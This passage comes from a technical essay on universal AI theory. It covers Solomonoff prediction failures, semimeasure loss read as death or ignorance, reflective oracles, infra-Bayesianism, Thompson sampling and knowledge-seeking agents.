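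The following rule builds a sequence $\alpha$ one bit at a time. The next bit is 0 if $M(\alpha_{<n}0)\le2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. If $M$ assigns the earlier bits a probability of at most $2^{-(n-1)}$, it can't assign more than $2^{-n}$ to both continuations, so the rule always picks a continuation within that limit. Therefore $M(\alpha_{1:n})\le2^{-n}$ for every $n$, and $\alpha$ is random for a fair coin, with $c=1$. The rule fixes every bit without using chance, although no program can compute them all.

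A program can, however, approximate $\alpha$ by sequences that only move upwards in alphabetical order. Hutter and Muchnik use this to define a semimeasure $\nu$ that assigns fair-coin probabilities to the sequences before $\alpha$ and zero probability to those after it. Wherever $\alpha$ has a 0 followed by a 1, replacing the 0 with a 1 would give a later sequence, so $\nu$ predicts the 0 with certainty. They mix $\nu$ and $M$ with weights 8/9 and 1/9. The mixture still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but it gives each of these zeros a probability of at least 2/3, where the fair coin gives 1/2. A 0 followed by a 1 occurs at a quarter of all positions in a random sequence, so the errors never become rare.

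This left open whether a better choice of universal prior would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, proved that for every universal mixture there is a random sequence $\alpha$ on which its forecasts fail to converge to 1/2. Since Wood and colleagues had shown that every sum over programs is such a mixture, the result also covers Solomonoff's original prior. The proof assumes that the forecasts for $\alpha$ converge to 1/2 and shows that one could then compress $\alpha$, which is impossible for a random sequence. An easier theorem in the same paper shows that the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than one by a fixed amount at infinitely many positions, so the probability $M$ assigns to the sequence ending does not shrink to zero.

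In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument and one of Lattimore and Hutter's from the fair coin to other computable distributions that satisfy a boundedness condition. He regards the failures as further reason to doubt that Solomonoff's predictor is the gold standard for learning.

The failure of $M$ matters little to an agent that watches a real coin, because the coin has probability zero of producing any of the sequences on which $M$ fails. Lattimore and Hutter cite a theorem of Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on sequences that are 2-random, meaning that they pass even the tests one could carry out with an oracle for the halting problem. A fair coin produces a 2-random sequence with probability one, but $\alpha$ isn't 2-random, since anyone with such an oracle could compute it. Hutter and Muchnik also construct a predictor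 $W$ that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but $W$ isn't universal, and they could not establish how fast it converges. In 2013 it was still an open question whether some universal semimeasure that isn't a mixture also converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

The gap between looking random and being predictable at the right odds is wider for agents with few hypotheses. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* replaces $M$ in the definition of randomness with a mixture over a smaller class. If that class consists of coins with gaps between their biases, the mixture's forecasts can fail to converge on sequences that count as random under the new definition. Coin C, whose bias is either 0.9 or 0.1, is an example. On the sequence HTHTHT…, neither bias ever gains a lasting advantage. The mixture never gives the sequence so far more than five times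 the probability that either biased coin gives it, so the sequence counts as random for both coins. Yet the mixture's forecast for heads alternates between 0.5 and 0.82 forever. AIXI would learn to predict the alternation, but an agent whose only hypotheses are these two coins can't.

### What a second draw would reveal

A single history, however long, cannot reveal some kinds of ignorance. Suppose someone takes a new coin from coin B's bag for every toss. The biases cancel out, so the record has exactly the same probabilities as one from a fair coin. If they toss each coin twice, they can soon tell the difference. Two tosses of the same coin match with probability 0.68, so 1,000 coins should give about 680 matches, compared with about 500 for fair coins.

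*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to machine-learning models. A model that gives heads a probability of 50% may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be averaging over two coins that it can't distinguish. In both cases it is calibrated, meaning that about half of its 50% predictions come true. Without assumptions about the true probabilities, a data set with one answer per question can't in general show which case applies.

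Johnson and colleagues therefore collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict both. The model sees the first answer before it predicts the second, which they compare to a student peeking at a neighbour's work. Peeking helps only a model that didn't already know the probabilities. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, they measure the benefit by

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\bigl(\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\bigr),$$

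where $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second answer if it was also the first. For coin B this is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, which is exactly the variance of the unknown bias. For a fair coin it is zero. They prove that this works in general: if the model is calibrated on pairs, $\hat V$ is the average squared distance between its forecasts and the true probabilities, over the questions it can't tell apart.

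In one experiment, the models predicted how human annotators would label ambiguous images. The better of the two pair-trained models estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the actual value was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, estimated 0.014 when its error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained model estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

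The guarantee depends on calibration, which is harder to achieve for language. Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π and used the ratio $\hat p(y\mid x)/\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ as a confidence score. Filtering by this score removed false statements at least as well as the other methods they tried. A calibrated model's score can't exceed 1, but their model's score was occasionally 10,000 or more, mostly for malformed sentences.

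AIXI has no pairs of this kind, because its complete history never recurs. Two tosses in a row can substitute for such a pair, but only under hypotheses in which the coin stays the same, not those in which every toss uses a new coin.

Even with pairs, the result depends on what stays fixed between the two draws. Suppose the predictor is asked for the first bit of a pseudorandom generator whose seed it doesn't know. If both draws use the same seed, the answers always match, $\hat V$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and all the uncertainty counts as ignorance. If each draw uses a new seed, the answers match half the time, $\hat V$ is zero, and all the uncertainty counts as chance. Someone who runs the experiment from outside can choose whether to reuse the seed. AIXI might find a button in its environment that seems to restart the generator, but it would also have to infer from its single history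 whether the button restores the old seed.

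## Uncertainty that is neither chance nor ordinary ignorance

For every coin so far, the probabilities of the next toss's outcomes added up to one. AIXI's mixture also contains environments whose probabilities add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing percepts. Suppose a machine reads its random tape as a binary fraction. It prints 0 if the fraction is below 0.5, prints 1 if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and computes forever without printing anything if it is above 0.8. As a hypothesis about the next percept, this machine gives 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.3. The missing 0.2 is its semimeasure loss.

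The mixture can't leave out defective hypotheses, whose probabilities sum to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions, so a computable list of hypotheses that contains all the proper ones also contains defective ones. They prove that the missing probability can always be consistently interpreted as the probability that the history ends. For each semimeasure $\nu$, exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits that interpretation, and the probability that the history ends at $x$ is the semimeasure loss at $x$.

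The 0.2 can therefore represent the probability that nothing comes next. Whether the agent should interpret it that way is a separate question, and the answer can change what it does.

### The missing probability as a chance of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If no percept arrives, the agent's policy receives no new history, so the agent never acts again.

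They compare this with a more familiar way to model death, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. For any environment with semimeasure loss, they construct another that sends the agent to such a state with the missing probability and gives it a reward of 0 there. Every policy has the same value in both environments, so AIXI behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though its formula doesn't mention death.

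This means that subtracting the same amount from every reward, which normally has no effect on an agent's choices, can change what the agent does. Suppose that in the last cycle a risky action leads to the hypothesis above, with a reward equal to the percept, while a safe action gives a certain reward of 0.4. The risky action is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent chooses the safe one. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the safe action is worth −0.6, but the risky action is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.5, so the agent chooses the risky one. With ordinary probabilities, the subtraction would have lowered both values by 1. Here death still counts as a reward of 0, which equals the worst percept's reward before the subtraction and the best percept's reward after it.

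Theorems by Martin, Everitt and Hutter cover the extreme case for AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such a fatal action whenever one is available. A designer can remove this dependence on the reward range by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

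On this reading the 0.2 is aleatoric, since it is a chance in the process itself, but AIXI can't learn its size from experience. The hypothesis has a normalised version that never stops producing percepts and assigns probability 0.625 to a 0 and 0.375 to a 1. Each percept is 1.25 times as probable under the normalised version, so each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky version by 0.8. After twenty cycles the odds have shifted by a factor of about 87 in favour of the normalised version. If the risky version is true, only about one agent in 87 lives that long, and the survivors draw the wrong conclusion. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of death goes to zero in any computable environment, whatever the true probability is.

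The estimate goes to zero only for the actions the agent takes. An agent that always stays away from a cliff gets no evidence about jumping, and can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### The missing probability as total ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output where agents die. They propose a second reading, in which the sequence continues but the hypothesis makes no prediction for part of it. If the hypothesis gives 0 a probability of at least 0.5 and 1 a probability of at least 0.3, the remaining 0.2 could belong to either. The hypothesis then represents a set of distributions in which the probability of 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.5.

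Theorists call this a credal set, and the study of such beliefs is imprecise probability. One motivation is an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which people can bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with known proportions or from one with unknown proportions. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that they tend to prefer the known urn whatever the colour. No single probability explains this. If the known urn is half black, someone who thinks black is less likely in the unknown urn should think the other colour is more likely there, and so prefer the unknown urn when betting on that colour. Similarly, many people would probably rather bet on coin A than on coin B.

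An agent with a credal set needs a rule for turning it into a value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative reward $f$ is

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty\nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

At each level $b$, the integrand is the probability that the hypothesis definitely assigns to a reward of at least $b$. Suppose percept 0 gives a reward of 1 and percept 1 gives a reward of 2. Every continuation gives at least 1, so the integrand is 1 for levels from 0 to 1. Only percept 1 gives more than 1, so the integrand is 0.3 for levels from 1 to 2. The integral is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

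For these semimeasures, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected reward in the credal set, so it is a pessimistic rule. In the example, giving all of the missing 0.2 to percept 0 produces the lowest value, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. A second term in the definition handles negative rewards, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the integral.

The table compares the two readings with a third option, normalisation, which spreads the missing probability over the percepts in proportion to the probability each already has. The safe action is the one from the earlier example, with its reward shifted by the same amount.

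| Rewards for percepts 0 and 1 | Death | Total ignorance (Choquet) | Normalisation | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.375 | 1.4 |
| −1 and 0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.625 | −0.6 |

Only the agent that equates silence with death ever prefers the risky action, and only when the rewards are negative.

In the first row, death and total ignorance give the same value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this holds whenever rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst that can follow a silence is then a reward of 0 forever, which death also gives. AIXI's standard formula uses rewards from 0 to 1, so it doesn't settle which reading is right.

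With other rewards, the readings can recommend opposite policies. In an example that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses action 2, the environment stops with probability ½ before giving the reward. Rewards have weight ½ in the first cycle, and the weight halves each cycle after that. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If stopping is death, always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔. If stopping means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in that cycle and every later one, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3.

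The Choquet integral also has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate its value from below for suitable utility functions. This isn't generally possible for the death reading with negative rewards. But the advantage is little evidence about which reading is true, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They suggest that a philosophically justified normalisation might be better, but neither the agent's evidence nor its formula provides one.

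### An opponent as powerful as AIXI

Krueger had also asked what happens if the agent's assumption about its environment is false. AIXI's assumption still holds in a random environment as long as a program can compute the probabilities. It fails when the environment is harder to compute than every hypothesis in the mixture, such as when the environment contains a second AIXI.

AIXI resembles the video-game player in *Embedded Agency* (2019), who can hold every possible game in his mind but never has to think about himself. Its hypotheses are lower semicomputable, but the agent that averages over them is not, so a second agent of the same kind is too complex to appear in the first agent's mixture. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that such an agent "just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". When the true environment is not in the mixture,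 the bound on total forecasting error no longer applies. AIXI might still predict the other agent well, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Game theorists met this difficulty before AIXI existed. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game each have a prior that gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that eventually no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. They called this condition on the priors a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors are over that class.

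The difficulty arises even in small classes of strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give an example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response that is also in the class. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response can fall outside the class. Adding that response would give the players new beliefs and new best responses. Including all computable strategies doesn't end the regress, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the strategies it predicts.

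### Oracles that randomise about themselves

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving every player and every hypothesis access to the same reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A question consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether $T$ prints 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. With $\lambda$ for the machine's output probabilities when it uses the oracle, the rules are

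$$\lambda(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad \lambda(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}.$$

If neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Letting the oracle randomise prevents a contradiction. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it is itself more likely than not to print 1, then prints 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the machine prints 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is less than ½, the machine prints 1 more often than not, so the rules require the oracle to always answer yes, which would make $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ is greater than ½, they require it to always answer no, which would make $q$ equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ must be ½, in which case the machine prints 1 half the time and neither rule applies.

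The oracle also fills in missing probability. For the hypothesis with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the answers switch at a single value between 0.3 and 0.5 and the oracle randomises only at that value. If that value is 0.4, the machine counts as printing 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This selects one member of the credal set. If the machine itself never consults the oracle, a different reflective oracle could select another.

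Every hypothesis is now a proper probability distribution, and Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture of all these hypotheses belongs to the class as well. So does a best policy for each environment. To choose between two actions, the agent builds a machine that prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{first action})-V(\text{second action})+1\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, the answer is yes, and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, and so may the action.

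These ties matter in matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin and the first wins if the sides match. If either player's move were predictable, the other could exploit it. When both show heads half the time, each is indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers can keep them at exactly those odds. Each player may know the other's program completely and still give heads a probability of ½ on the other's next move. This uncertainty comes from the requirement that the players' predictions of each other be consistent, not from ignorance about the program or a random process in the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic best policies always exist, but a machine with the oracle typically can't compute them.

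Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and agents that use them can be too, unlike AIXI in its default form. But in an unknown game, priors like those that Leike and Hutter constructed can keep an agent following a poor policy. For example, when two players with such priors play matching pennies, one can repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the other always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds in three and could win every round by always showing heads, but neither player ever tries anything else.

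Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The draws make it explore, so the probability that its policy is nearly a best response approaches one. Wyeth and colleagues extended these results to games with more than two actions. They also found that the 2016 paper's statement and proof of Kalai and Lehrer's original problem were not quite correct, and supplied a proof for repeated games whose rules the players know. All the results require the players to share one oracle, and the players still have unlimited computing power.

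### Agents that predict their own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses a variant called joint AIXI, which uses the universal mixture to predict the whole history, including its own actions, instead of treating those actions only as inputs.

This changes what the agent learns from its own action. Suppose there are two equally credible hypotheses. According to the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and the next reward is 1 whatever it does. According to the second, it presses with probability 0.1 and the next reward is 0 whatever it does. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 whether it presses or not. Joint AIXI treats pressing as evidence for the first hypothesis, so it expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't. It therefore presses the button, although pressing has no effect on the reward.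 Evidential decision theory is the philosophers' name for the rule of choosing the action that would be the best news.

Joint AIXI also can't rely on the usual convergence theorem, since its actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions in the simplest possible responsive environment, where each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. On the same sequences, the mixture in ordinary AIXI never gives them less than a fixed positive probability.

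The cause is the missing probability described at the start of this section. Normalising the universal mixture makes its forecasts for the copied percepts approach certainty, however the adversary chooses the actions. So in the original mixture the probability of the wrong percept also vanishes, but the mixture keeps assigning some probability to no percept arriving at all. Normalisation works for every deterministic environment of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely to work for stochastic environments, but the problem is open. This is one of the few places in the theory where an environment's randomness might make it harder to learn. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions on which it fails.

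Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by using reflective oracles to give such agents a grain of truth, which means that the agent's true universe is among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent is uncertain about its own future behaviour and learns about it from its history.

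They also prove that with a universal prior over universes, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. A universe that contains two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, because the description needs to include the code only once. The agent therefore expects others to resemble it to some extent.

In a prisoner's dilemma this expectation can lead to cooperation. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that its opponent will make the same choice as it does, its expected reward is $3p$ for cooperating and $5-4p$ for defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 5/7. An agent like AIXI treats its own action as an outside input, so it gives the opponent's choice the same probability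 whether it cooperates or defects, and therefore defects. Meulemans and colleagues consider the cooperative reasoning rational for an agent that is part of its world. Causal decision theorists would object that the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's move. The convergence theorem guarantees only that each agent's policy becomes nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, so it doesn't resolve this dispute.

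### Infra-Bayesianism and the worst case

Reflective oracles enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agents that use it. Kosoy instead accepts that the truth may lie outside any class of complete hypotheses. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* defines as a theory of reinforcement learning for this case. Diffractor and Vanessa present it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* as a solution to the grain-of-truth problem and to misspecified priors in general.

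In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose the bits at even positions of a sequence come from a fair coin and the bits at odd positions come from an agent too complex to model. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to all the bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are fair, with no restriction on the odd ones. The theory's basic objects generalise credal sets, so they could also represent the machine that predicts 0.5, 0.3 and silence.

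Given a set $B$ of environments, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in B}V_\nu^\pi.$$

Diffractor and Vanessa argue that because the agent has no probability distribution over the set of environments, it could face any of them, including the worst. They call the imaginary adversary that picks the environment Murphy. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 for guessing a bit correctly. On an even-numbered bit, the agent expects to gain 0.1, so it buys the ticket. On an odd-numbered bit, the worst case is a certain loss of 0.4, so it declines. In matching pennies against an unknown opponent, an agent that always shows heads might lose every round. If it can toss a coin whose result the opponent can't foresee, it wins half the time against anyone.

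One objection is that the worst case can be very different from what usually happens. A person might have a fatal stroke in the next minute, but nobody plans the day on that assumption. Defenders of the theory reply that the agent still has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. With weights $w_i$ on sets $B_i$, it maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{\nu\in B_i}V_\nu^\pi.$$

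A hypothesis can cap the probability of a stroke in the next minute at one in a million and leave its timing open. In the worst case, the agent then loses at most a millionth of the total reward at stake. A hypothesis that allows anything gives every policy the same worst-case value, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. The agent can also learn by shifting weight towards hypotheses that fit its history.

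The reply is convincing about strokes, but an environment can lie outside every set the agent considers, and then the worst case in those sets guarantees nothing about the real environment. Larger sets make this less likely, but they also reduce the guaranteed reward. The theory makes it easier to include the true environment, since a hypothesis has to be right only about the part it describes, but someone still has to choose the sets. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend in place of their own, still uses a framework that requires learning to be possible within the agent's class of hypotheses.

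Another difficulty is that the minimum depends on how one groups the hypotheses. A fair coin can be modeled as a single random environment, in which a bet wins half the time. It can also be modeled as a set of deterministic environments, each with a fixed sequence of flips, and in the worst of these every bet loses.

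## Decision rules for which the difference matters

Other decision rules besides the worst-case rule use individual hypotheses instead of their average. Agents that follow them can also act differently depending on how one describes a fair coin.

An agent faces the same choice in every cycle. It can take a sure reward of 0.6, or guess how a fair coin will land and receive 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The agent sees the toss whatever it chooses, so it learns nothing extra by guessing. In one version of its beliefs, the only hypothesis is that the coin is fair. In the other, each hypothesis fixes every toss in advance, and the hypotheses are weighted so that heads and tails are equally likely each time.

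AIXI averages over its hypotheses before it compares actions. A bet is worth 0.5 if the coin is fair. It is also worth 0.5 under the recordings, because those in which the guess is right have half of the total weight. AIXI therefore takes the 0.6 in both cases.

### The same bet under other rules

An agent using Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. If the fair coin is the only hypothesis, the agent always draws it and takes the 0.6. If the hypotheses are recordings, the one it draws fixes the next toss, so a bet looks certain to pay 1 and the agent bets. The recording agrees with the real coin half the time, so the agent averages 0.5. Drawing again doesn't help, because the recordings that fit all the tosses so far are still evenly divided on the next one.

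An optimist acts on the most favourable hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. Any recording that fits the past makes a bet worth 1, so the optimist also bets in every cycle and averages 0.5.

To a worst-case agent with recordings, a bet is worth 0, because some recording makes any guess wrong.

| Decision rule | Value of a bet, one fair coin | Value of a bet, recordings | Average reward, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
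| AIXI's average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimism | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The worst-case agent does as well as AIXI here only because the sure reward is the better choice. If the sure reward falls to 0.4, AIXI bets, but the worst-case agent with recordings takes the 0.4, and would take even 0.01. As in matching pennies, it can avoid this by choosing its guess with a private coin toss. Pessimistic agents that can defer to a human mentor apply the worst-case rule only to hypotheses that are still plausible.

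With a biased coin, the hypotheses can also change which side the agent bets on. Suppose coin C has turned out to land heads nine times in ten. A Thompson sampler whose hypotheses are the two biased coins soon bets on heads every time and wins 0.9 of its bets. If its hypotheses are recordings, then with probability 0.9 it draws one in which heads comes next, so it bets on tails in one cycle out of ten and wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the decomposition has one combined process, there is only one hypothesis to draw, so the agent maximizes expected reward under its whole predictive distribution, as AIXI does.

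AIXI's formula leaves this choice open. With the copying program, an agent could draw only the header and treat the unread tape as random, in which case it would take the 0.6. If it also drew the rest of the tape, it would bet.

### What Thompson sampling guarantees

Despite such results, drawing a single hypothesis has an advantage: a Thompson sampler sometimes tries actions that the average over hypotheses would rule out. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use this method to overcome the bad priors that can trap AIXI.

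Their agent draws a hypothesis, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of cycles after which the remaining rewards carry less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the effective horizon is about 300 cycles. Over time, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, so the agent looks further and further ahead.

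Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a countable class of environments, each with positive prior weight. The environments can be stochastic, and the agent may see only part of what happens in them. The theorem states that for every true environment $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h_{<t})\bigr]\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampler's policy and the values count discounted rewards from cycle $t$ onwards. The expected gap between the agent and the best possible policy therefore disappears. The theorem gives no rate, and it doesn't say that the gap disappears with probability one, so the agent may go on making occasional bad draws.

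The proof first shows that, with probability one, the weights converge and the weight of the true environment doesn't go to zero. The predictions of the hypotheses that keep their weight then converge to the mixture's predictions about the results of the agent's actual behaviour. That behaviour includes the best policy for each of these hypotheses, because the agent continues to draw each one with at least some minimum probability. Their predictions about the results of those policies must therefore converge too, so the best policy for the hypothesis the agent has drawn is nearly best in the true environment.

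If the class contains only deterministic programs, it omits the fair coin, so the theorem doesn't apply. As before, every program eventually predicts a toss wrongly and loses all its weight. The programs also never agree with the mixture, since each gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0 or 1, while the mixture gives it about ½. A class of all infinite recordings would contain the actual sequence, but it would be uncountable, and a uniform prior over it would give each sequence a weight of zero.

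If the class contains the fair coin as well as the programs, the theorem applies again. The sampler may still draw a program that happens to fit the past and bet on it, but it does so less and less often.

The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current history. In the earlier example, a button permanently changes a reward of 0.5 to 1 in one environment and to 0 in another. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on these environments, AIξ never presses the button, while a Thompson sampler presses it with probability 0.3 at each draw and so is certain to press it eventually. If the second environment is the true one, the sampler then receives 0 forever. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy can do better once the button has been pressed.

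Leike and colleagues therefore add a second result about regret, which is the total reward an agent gives up by not following the best policy from the start. If the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, and the discounting meets some minor conditions, regret grows more slowly than the number of cycles. In the betting example, the agent can recover from a lost bet at once, but with recordings the guarantee fails because of the missing hypothesis, and regret grows by 0.1 in every cycle.

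### Optimism and the simplest hypothesis

Optimism can also make an agent explore. Sunehag and Hutter developed optimistic agents for general environments, most fully in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Such an agent chooses the hypothesis and policy that together have the highest expected reward, and follows that policy until the hypothesis fails.

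For a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one, the argument for optimality is short. Each failure rules out at least one hypothesis, so eight hypotheses allow at most seven failures. After the last failure, the agent receives exactly the reward its chosen hypothesis predicts. This is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true environment, because the agent could also have chosen the true environment as its hypothesis.

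In a stochastic environment, a single percept rarely refutes a hypothesis, so the optimist drops a hypothesis once the probability it assigned to the history falls below a fixed fraction of the highest probability any hypothesis assigned. Suppose the fraction is 1/1,000 and the class contains the true environment and ten false ones. By the bound on the gambler's winnings, each false hypothesis has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever assigning the history more than 1,000 times the probability that the true one does. The true one therefore survives with a probability of at least 99%.

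Both arguments assume that the true environment is in the class. A class of deterministic programs doesn't contain a fair coin, and if the class is infinite, there is always another program that fits the past, so the optimist always has a reason to bet.

Adding the fair coin to the class makes Thompson sampling safe, but not this optimist. After ten tosses, some recording assigns the history a probability of 1, while the coin assigns it 1/1,024. With a threshold of 1/1,000, the agent drops the coin, which is the true hypothesis. Thompson sampling avoids this because it also uses prior weights, and the recordings' prior weight is divided among those that match the ten tosses and all those that don't. Sunehag and Hutter also treat countable classes, but in that case the agent adds new hypotheses only gradually.

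Another agent, called the MDL agent after the principle of minimum description length, acts on the simplest hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. With deterministic programs it bets in every cycle, as the optimist does, because the simplest program that fits the past always determines the next toss. With stochastic hypotheses it can fail in the opposite way, by never giving up a false hypothesis.

### Agents that seek knowledge

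Some agents try to gain knowledge instead of reward, and their goal depends on the difference between ignorance and randomness. Orseau (2011) proposed the first universal agent of this type in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. It needs no teacher to give it rewards and explores its world as well as possible. It learns and plans as AIξ does and differs only in its goal.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, survey three versions, each called a KSA, for knowledge-seeking agent. For a single percept $e$, with $\xi(e)$ as the probability that the agent gave it, the goals are

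$$u_{\text{Square}}=-\xi(e),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}=-\log_2\xi(e),\qquad u_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{Ent}(w)-\mathrm{Ent}(w\mid e).$$

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA both value percepts to which they assigned low probability. Shannon-KSA's average utility is the entropy of its forecast, and Square-KSA's is minus the sum of the squared probabilities. KL-KSA, named after Kullback and Leibler's measure of information, values a fall in the entropy of its weights $w$, so it is rewarded for becoming more certain about which hypothesis is true. Its average gain is the mutual information between hypothesis and percept, which is the epistemic part of the entropy split.

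The three goals lead to similar behaviour if every hypothesis is deterministic. A percept can then be uncertain only if the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it learns something from every surprise. With stochastic hypotheses, a percept can also be improbable because of noise, and the first two agents can't distinguish noise from their own ignorance.

Suppose an agent can watch the fair coin or open a box that contains either a 0 or a 1, with equal weight on each. The table gives the average gain from each choice.

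| Agent | Coin, as one random hypothesis | Coin, as recordings | Box, first time | Box, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Shannon-KSA | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| KL-KSA | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

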